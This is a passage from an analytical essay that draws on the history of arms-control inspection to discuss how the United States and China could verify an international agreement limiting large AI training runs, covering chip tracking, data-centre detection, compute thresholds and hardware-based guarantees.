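Soviet negotiators regarded compulsory inspections as a cover for espionage, though in 1959 they agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where they had no military secrets to lose. The treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind for which a ban would have required inspectors on the ground, and both countries continued them.

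### Safeguards and the unequal bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, while states without them promise not to acquire any. Those states may still enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel if they admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors report to a board of 35 states, with 13 seats reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The agency cannot impose sanctions or authorise force, but the board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which has both powers.

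Iran shows both the uses and the limits of international inspection. An Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, exposed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring. Critics of that agreement thought Iran could still hide some work. Favourable inspection reports did not keep the United States in the agreement. Washington withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while the agency was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran then gradually stopped complying.

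The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence that the strongest rivals will open up to each other, because its inspectors mostly go to other countries. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Historians disagree about how far the superpowers coerced other states into joining and how far those states extracted concessions in return. The same motive might make it easy for Washington and Beijing to support a treaty that let American and Chinese companies train frontier models under supervision and forbade everyone else to train them.

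Nuclear safeguards show that a state may want its adversary to inspect it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites West German officials who worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors working for the International Atomic Energy Agency would steal industrial secrets. The officials also recognised that inspections would let Moscow see that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

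### Rivals at each other's factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best test of the claim that rivals cannot accept inspection. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Mobile launchers could move these missiles at night, so satellites could not keep track of them.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares two rounds of negotiation over these missiles. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. In the second, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one production plant and designed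 a sensor for its gate that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Such a device was needed because the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another instrument that told the two apart by measuring neutrons. American officials accepted the arrangement knowing that it would miss some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Each country destroyed its missiles while the other watched.

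The START I treaty, in force from 1994, let each side inspect suspicious sites at short notice and station officers around the clock at certain plants, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. New START, which replaced it in 2011, provided for periodic inspections and exchanges of data. Russia stopped admitting inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. The treaty expired in February 2026.

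Rivals can accept inspection without an enforcer, as two of the most heavily armed in history did. But the lack of a common authority made it easy to leave. Nobody could compel Russia to readmit the inspectors, and its stated reason for excluding them had nothing to do with missile numbers. A quarrel over Taiwan, for example, could disrupt an agreement on AI training in the same way. Under New START, losing inspectors was tolerable for a time because satellites could still photograph silos and a large missile force takes years to build. The same interruption would be far more dangerous if a secret training run took only months to become decisive.

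Sceptics doubt that governments act on what inspectors find. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, contends that Washington is usually reluctant to denounce violations, because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The end of the INF Treaty lends this some support, since the United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. By contrast, *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) holds that verified pacts arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. Neither side can know what would have happened without the treaties. But NIPP's complaint is a real problem for any model that assumes a victim responds as soon as it learns of cheating.

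### A ban with nobody to check it

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no standing body to verify compliance and no formal inspection process, so members rely on voluntary reports and consultation. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built a large weapons programme, which came to light through defectors rather than through the convention.

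Negotiators later tried to add a verification system. War on the Rocks attributes their failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and partly to the technology. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the building around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposal because it would have exposed proprietary information.

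A treaty can be useful without inspectors. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and in London in 1930 had none, and they restrained the building of battleships for over a decade. Battleships were easier to monitor than Soviet biological weapons because spies could see a ship in the yard years before it was ready, but could not see what was being grown inside a fermenter.

### Why inspection can endanger the inspected

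Coe and Vaynman explain this pattern with a general theory. They ask why two states rarely negotiate the same settlement that an arms race would produce, when doing so would save them the expense of arming, which came to about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it. But the rival may then learn more than whether the state is complying.

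Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period the watcher offers a settlement, and the other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest secretly in arms at a cost *c*. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and success shows at once. If it fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be the total the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and let *G* be what the arming state gains by succeeding rather than being punished. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the watcher can make compliance worthwhile if

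[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *c*.

The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *c* is 0.5. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the watcher needs to detect at least 17% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 30% and nothing else changes, it needs to detect at least 79%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. When spies and satellites can meet it, states can make a deal without inspectors, known in the theory as a closed deal.

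An open deal, with inspectors, also has to meet a security requirement. If the inspecting state learns enough to win a war or an arms race more easily, it may prefer to exploit that knowledge. The inspected state can also expel the inspectors and arm openly. A deal can survive only if it is valuable enough to give each side at least what it would get from its best way out. Inspectors therefore need enough access to reassure the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one. If no level of access does both, no agreement is possible, even if neither side intends to cheat.

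The response window matters for a pause in AI training, as the game models imply, although one result seems to contradict them. According to that result, if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however fast one side could arm and however slowly the other could respond, because the first side would arm just as fast without a deal. But the model behind this result leaves out the time needed to restart a programme. A country that had paused its training might need a month or two to resume, and would then be further behind than if it had never stopped.

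The evidence comes from Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though the theory does not necessarily explain all of that spending.

Between the wars, governments limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, so observation from outside was not enough. Inspection could have worked, as the Allies had shown by supervising Germany's disarmament after 1918. France insisted on inspection, but Britain resisted because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers worried about France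 finding this out as well as Germany, since the French might have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend them. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and the office was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam also lived in the palaces and relied on the office to protect his life. He had reason to fear that inspections would endanger him, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

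Coe and Vaynman think that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspection and that both countries would have avoided the 2003 war. Recordings of Saddam's meetings strongly support the first claim. The second is less certain because it assumes that Washington wanted only disarmament. Either way, a state with something legitimate to protect can easily look as if it is cheating. An AI company would have the same problem if it kept inspectors out of a data centre because an intelligence agency also used it.

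Three things could ease the conflict between openness and security. States can use a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether each side has complied, as long as both believe it is impartial and free of spies. They can also develop better ways of monitoring from outside. And open societies are easier to check because so much about them is already public. Coe and Vaynman add that imperfect access may be worth accepting. The 2015 agreement with Iran gave inspectors access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases, where they might have gathered information for an attack. Demanding access to the bases as well might have prevented any agreement.

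### Telling weapons from industry

Vaynman and Volpe use two features of a technology to judge how much worse it makes this conflict. The first is whether outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on its appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The second is how widely armies and industries use it. Inspectors who visit a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products, while those who visit a uranium plant learn mostly about uranium.

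Their survey covers 24 technologies. Some changed so much over time that they count more than once, which makes 29 episodes in all.

| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | 2 | Agreements with few obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 |
| No | Narrowly | 6 | Sometimes intrusive inspection, as with nuclear fuel, and sometimes no agreement |
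| Yes | Widely | 16 | Often agreements checked from outside or by restricted inspection, as with warships and armoured vehicles |
| No | Widely | 5 | Almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons, drones and satellites after 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". Satellites moved into it as they improved. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned strategic weapons from orbit without providing for verification, because American officials were confident they could recognise such a weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite systems, the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove it was harmless, and three rounds of talks failed.

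Limits on long-range missiles became easier to agree on once missiles could be distinguished from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze, but the Soviet military and space programmes shared boosters and launch sites, and the Soviets refused the inspections needed to tell the two apart. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

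Coe and Vaynman credit this success mainly to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that the rockets had become easier to tell apart. Both probably mattered, since a satellite can count silos only if missiles are in silos. For AI, the first explanation suggests improving ways to watch data centres, while the second suggests making permitted computing look different from forbidden computing, for example by putting the two in separate buildings.

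The survey is an imperfect test of the theory because its categories are broad and the same scholars devised the theory and classified the cases. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because it is unverifiable, even though the theory predicts that states would not have reached such an agreement. The contrast between missiles and satellites is more persuasive because it involves the same two governments in the same years.

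Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and they expect governments to refuse to reveal those workings because they will use similar systems everywhere. This is a strong argument against a treaty that permits civilian models and bans military ones. It has less force against a limit on the size of training runs, which would apply whatever the model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar solution to the problem of the 1920s, in which the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that any vehicle factory would have been a violation. The harm to civilian life would have been enormous. A cap that affected only the few largest training runs would do much less harm, though it would still give up whatever good the forbidden models might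 do.

Such a cap would remove the need to distinguish civilian from military training runs, but inspections could still expose secrets. An inspected data centre might also serve an army or hold a company's most valuable methods. How far engineers can measure training runs without revealing those secrets is a technical question.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could instead regulate what states do with such technologies. They concede that this allows a response only after the damage is done, which is little use against an AI system that nobody can withdraw. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they later propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to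 gain access to government contracts. However, the cartel would not limit a dangerous civilian training run.

### What anarchy explains, and what treaties leave out

States had no common authority in 1922, 1946, 1963 or 1987, so the lack of one cannot explain why they agreed in some of those years and not in others. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II limits on missiles, which were easy to identify. At the time, their talks on anti-satellite weapons, which were harder to identify, were making no progress.

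The cases differed in politics and the balance of nuclear forces as well as in technology. The INF talks succeeded after the Americans redesigned the inspections and Gorbachev came to power, and nobody can say how much each change contributed. Only the United States had the bomb when it proposed the Baruch Plan, while both sides had thousands of warheads by the time of the later treaties.

Anarchy still matters in Coe and Vaynman's theory. The monitoring state would like to promise never to exploit what its inspectors see, but no higher authority can make that promise binding. In the usual argument from anarchy, the inspected state is the one nobody can trust. Coe and Vaynman's version suggests a different remedy, which is to design agreements that limit what inspectors can learn, so that the promise matters less.

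All these conclusions face the objection that treaties are a biased sample, because states tend to sign when a limit requires them to give up little. In *House of Cards* (1992), Colin Gray argued that arms control is available only when states do not need it, because the hostility that makes it necessary also prevents agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues more mildly that one should ask whether adversaries will negotiate at all before asking how to verify an agreement. A signature may also mislead about a government's aims. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that governments have sought advantage as well as disarmament and stability, often in the same treaty.

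Gray's paradox goes too far. The Cuban crisis pushed two frightened enemies towards an agreement, and the INF Treaty removed missiles that both sides considered dangerous. The studies by Coe and Vaynman and by Vaynman and Volpe also reduce the bias by examining failed talks along with successful ones, but they cannot remove it because some rivals never begin to talk. Vaynman and Volpe also exclude components of weapons, such as microprocessors, because including them would have unfairly favored their theory. Overseers of AI training would most likely count chips, so the survey contains no close precedent.

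How much the bias matters depends on the claim. A single treaty under which rivals accepted inspection refutes the view that they never can, however unusual its circumstances. Estimating the chance that Washington and Beijing will agree on AI would require a list of all the agreements that states wanted and did not get, and no such list exists.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Fujimoto and Benz defend the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons on three grounds: both could do catastrophic harm, the ideas of nuclear deterrence are already familiar, and nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers making verification work. The third is the strongest. Frontier training also depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain, as bombs depend on enriched uranium or plutonium. Hatz cites a 2023 study in which Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about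 as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in serious ways. Companies rather than governments lead its development. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than nuclear material. A thief can copy a stolen model but not a stolen warhead. No event has yet persuaded the world of the danger from AI as Hiroshima did for the bomb. And if Vaynman and Volpe are right that states accepted nuclear inspectors because nuclear technology had so little connection to their other activities, the best-known example of inspection succeeded for a reason that does not apply to AI.

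Hatz replies that an analogy between two different technologies can still be useful because it can show what will not work. Many of the works in the review reject a direct copy of the IAEA for AI on those grounds. The sensor at the Soviet factory gate is a better precedent than the agency as a whole, because it revealed only what the two sides had agreed to check, whether a missile was of the banned type. An instrument that measured only the size of a training run would similarly limit what inspectors learned. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can yet show that a model is safe. Inspectors would therefore have a much harder job under an agreement that depended on judging a model's dangers.

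The greatest difference between nuclear and AI agreements may be how much a single violation matters. By the time of SALT, each superpower could destroy the other many times over, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. Coe and Vaynman note that, for this reason, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. An AI agreement would likewise need more monitoring if one secret training run could give a country a decisive lead than if rivals could soon catch up.

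Negotiators over AI also have less time than nuclear negotiators had. Forty-one years passed between the Baruch Plan and the INF Treaty. In that time the superpowers learned to monitor each other and repeatedly failed to agree on inspections before they succeeded. Nuclear weapons changed slowly enough to allow that delay. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, AI negotiations that took as long would produce inspections for data centres that were no longer needed to train one.

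## What inspectors could verify about a training run

War on the Rocks describes a useful reference agreement, under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and a joint secretariat monitors them. Suppose the threshold for declaring a run is 10^26 operations. Each country's law would have to bind cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters as well as laboratories. The two governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and how they would respond. They would also need help from other countries that host chips.

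The amount of compute used to train a model is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe. The paper uses compute thresholds instead because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough for that.

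Confirming that a declared run took place is much easier than showing that no undeclared run did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists the burden of proving such negatives among the main challenges. To rule out a secret run, a state has to account for all the chips that could carry it out, so monitoring has to begin long before anyone trains a model.

### From the chip factory to the training log

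Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these plants could enter each new chip in a register and follow it through testing and packaging to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

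The next step is to check where the chips go after a sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends checking whether a chip is still where its licence allows, whether the buyer is legitimate and whether anyone is using it for a forbidden purpose. Avellar and Grunewald think American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could do these checks within about a year. They designed the checks for American export controls but note that an international agreement could use them too. Chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese buyers need no American licence, so China would have to open its own records for inspectors to track them.

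A register of new chips does not cover those already in use. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for several very large clusters, though it is unlikely that one government has them all. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch looked only for the biggest and most visible data centres, and the ones in its catalogue account for 15% of the chips.

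Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Joshua Clymer tested a program that searches satellite images for them, and it found every site in the sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It missed all four smaller sites. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers that look out of place beside a small building, while 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They add that a government might be able to hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

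Inspectors could also use electricity records to look for data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Inspectors can therefore use utility records to decide where to look, but not to determine what the computers are doing.

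At a declared cluster, inspectors would count the chips and compare the serial numbers with the register. For a small cluster, the count and the dates of operation might be nearly enough to show that the operators had stayed under the limit. If 10,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, they could perform only 5 × 10^25 operations in 60 days of continuous use, half the limit. But 100,000 chips at full speed would pass the limit of 10^26 operations in 12 days. Almost any large data centre could exceed the limit within a month, so inspectors there would also need to know how the operators used the chips.

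Inspectors would need workload records, which show which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Their main task would be to distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer users' requests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives an example of what a company can report without describing individual jobs. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety work during one week in July. Anthropic reported this figure itself, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

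The secretariat would also have to add up records across companies and countries, because a developer might divide one run among several of them so that each part stayed under the limit. War on the Rocks describes this as a problem of accounting rather than detection, because inspectors may know about every cluster and still not realise that the parts belong to the same run.

### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

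Training runs do not use chips at full speed. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second but run at 40% of capacity, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days to reach the same total.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, the time needed to match the original run will fall quickly.

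| Chips in the cluster | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | 19 hours |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 16 months | 80 days |

In this example, a training run that would take 10,000 chips most of a year today could be done in seven weeks on the same number of chips a year from now. After two years, 1,000 chips could do it in under three months, and Clymer's program missed every site that small. The other parties would therefore have less time to respond to violations, which would also be harder to find.

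The sixfold rate is uncertain. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues cited a slower estimate in 2023, tenfold every two years, which gives 9 and 92 days after one year instead of 5 and 48. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones, so gains at the frontier may overstate what a small secret project could achieve. A secret project would also have to know about the new methods. On the other hand, AI may now be speeding up the research that produces them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate covers all sources of progress, so it does not show that efficiency is improving twice as fast.

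A limit of 10^26 operations is already too high to catch many frontier models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) includes a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that in training. Some of these models advanced the frontier, but the reference agreement would not have required Anthropic to declare the runs that produced them.

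Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish draws a similar conclusion in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish says that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish thinks the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret, so governments negotiating a threshold without those figures could easily choose one that misses the models they are worried about.

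Defenders of thresholds meant them only as a rough measure of danger. In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that they spared small companies from rules meant for the largest ones, and that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a good argument then, but Anthropic's figures weaken it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes thresholds as an initial filter that governments must keep revising, and cites a recommendation to revise them as often as every couple of months. Two rival governments would find it hard to renegotiate a treaty that often, though they could let a technical body adjust the threshold within agreed bounds.

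Experts disagree about how much computation a training run should use before it falls under oversight. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose a systemic risk, while proposals for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^27. Some thresholds count only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous runs, but it also covers many more companies and requires inspectors to find much smaller computing clusters.

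OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting pretraining loss instead. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that this measure misses what reinforcement learning adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into units differently and use different data, which makes their loss figures hard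 to compare.

The reference agreement would be better if it counted the operations in every stage of training. Reinforcement learning runs on chips too, so the same records would cover it. Governments could add tests of finished models, as Kaplan recommends, but those tests come after the training run and require much more access.

### Inspectors, proofs and equipment

In their paper on US-China cooperation, Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They note that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that both countries would have to accept them.

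Oversight depends on people who can see what a company is doing. Inspectors might visit data centres, read internal records and interview engineers, and whistleblowers might tell them where to look. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that a slowdown need not wait for futuristic technology, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies.

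This approach has the most practical experience behind it. Treaty inspectors have worked in missile factories, and outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the promise and difficulty of such work. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

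A treaty could adopt the same rule about redactions, but doing so would require much more trust. Anthropic invited an American organisation to assess it. Under a treaty, Anthropic might have to admit auditors who answered partly to Beijing, and Chinese companies auditors who answered partly to Washington. Each company would have to trust the auditors with its secrets, and the rival government would have to believe that the company had not withheld anything important from the auditors.

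Proof-based verification requires less trust in people. Yonadav Shavit proposed one such method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and a simple version might work as follows. Before a run, the developer gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of its training code and data. The fingerprint would no longer match if anyone changed either. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The verifier later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next on a secure computer, and compares the results. If 5% of the intervals were false, checking 60 random intervals would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of exposing at least one false interval.

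Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating the training, without taking the code, the data or the model out of the building. But the computer that repeats the training has to be trusted, and small differences in how chips round numbers mean that even honest results may not match exactly. The method also shows only that the declared run happened as described. The company could train another model elsewhere, so the method is useful only if inspectors can also account for the company's remaining chips.

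Infrastructure-based verification puts measuring equipment in or around the data centre. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* mentions network taps, power monitors and proof of secure erasure. A network tap measures the data passing between computers, which helps because a large training run usually requires many chips to exchange data constantly. Proof of secure erasure shows that a chip's memory holds no hidden program. The verifier can have the operator fill the memory with random data, leaving no room for anything else, and then ask questions that only a chip holding all that data could answer in time.

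Meters and network taps are ordinary equipment, but a system that two rival governments would accept is still under development. Amodo, which is building some of the tools, says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. Each side would also have to trust whoever made and installed the equipment.

The approaches work best together. Koopmanschap and Barten imagine a data centre with inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, power and network meters, and repeated samples of declared work. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this arrangement to prevent violations at monitored sites, but they do not analyse how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Without a common authority, neither government could assume that the other would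 let inspectors switch off its chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, finds that existing hardware is good enough to verify some agreements, and that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But if efficiency improves sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 216 during three years of preparation. Monitoring designed to catch a run of 10^26 operations would then have to catch one of about 5 × 10^23.

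### Guarantees built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building part of the inspection into AI chips. Each chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small guarantee processor, which could certify what the chip had done or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. Under the reference agreement, inspectors might use the processor to confirm, without reading the company's code, that a chip had not taken part in an undeclared run.

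Rivals would need a good reason to trust such a device, because a country that designed the processor could hide a weakness in it. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest adapting open designs that experts everywhere can examine, or developing a new one together and requiring engineers to justify each choice. If the two sides could not cooperate on a design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock itself whenever the two produced different results. Each side could also build the protective case around the other's chips, since it would want that case to be hard to open.

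Even well-designed devices could be altered during production. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and representatives of both sides in the factories, random assignment of devices to testing centres, and a detailed examination of about one device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, the chance of examining at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. For 10,000 devices, it would be almost 100%, though the examiners would still have to recognise the alteration. Sampling is therefore good at preventing a secret training run on many altered chips, but much less useful against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

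Companies already sell chips with some of the security features such a device would need, but Aarne and Petrie think commercial versions are probably not secure enough for rival states. The complete system exists only as a design. It would also not cover the millions of AI chips already in use, so governments would have to register those chips and monitor them in other ways.

Digital signatures are another possible weakness, because a forged signature would let a forbidden run pass as a permitted one. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that American agencies and large technology companies have urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Engineers would need a way to update the signatures on installed chips without letting either government change the rules.

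### A treaty with much lower limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement much stricter than the reference case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The ban would have covered the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about 4 × 10^24 operations.

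A cluster of 100,000 chips working at 40% of capacity performs 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Inspectors who read its logs once a month could discover a violation only long after it ended. The draft therefore gathers chips into monitored facilities and, at first, gives inspectors continuous physical access to them. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could replace some inspections and let companies use the chips more freely.

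Outside those facilities, nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of capacity, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore train a model without the required approval and without any inspector seeing its chips, but it could hardly reach the banned level. If algorithms became six times more efficient, the same chips could match that five-year run in ten months.

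For that reason the draft also restricts research into better training methods. This restriction is the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs used only approved methods. Governments have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons, but a better algorithm may leave almost no physical trace until someone uses it, and the ban would affect research with many harmless uses.

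Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also acknowledge that the political will is missing and that verification might leak sensitive information. Under the plan, the United States and China would each collect their own evidence instead of relying on a central inspectorate, which suits a world without a common authority particularly well. This would make it harder for either country to dismiss the findings, but would also send more of each country's secrets directly to its rival.

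### Keeping the signal apart from the secrets

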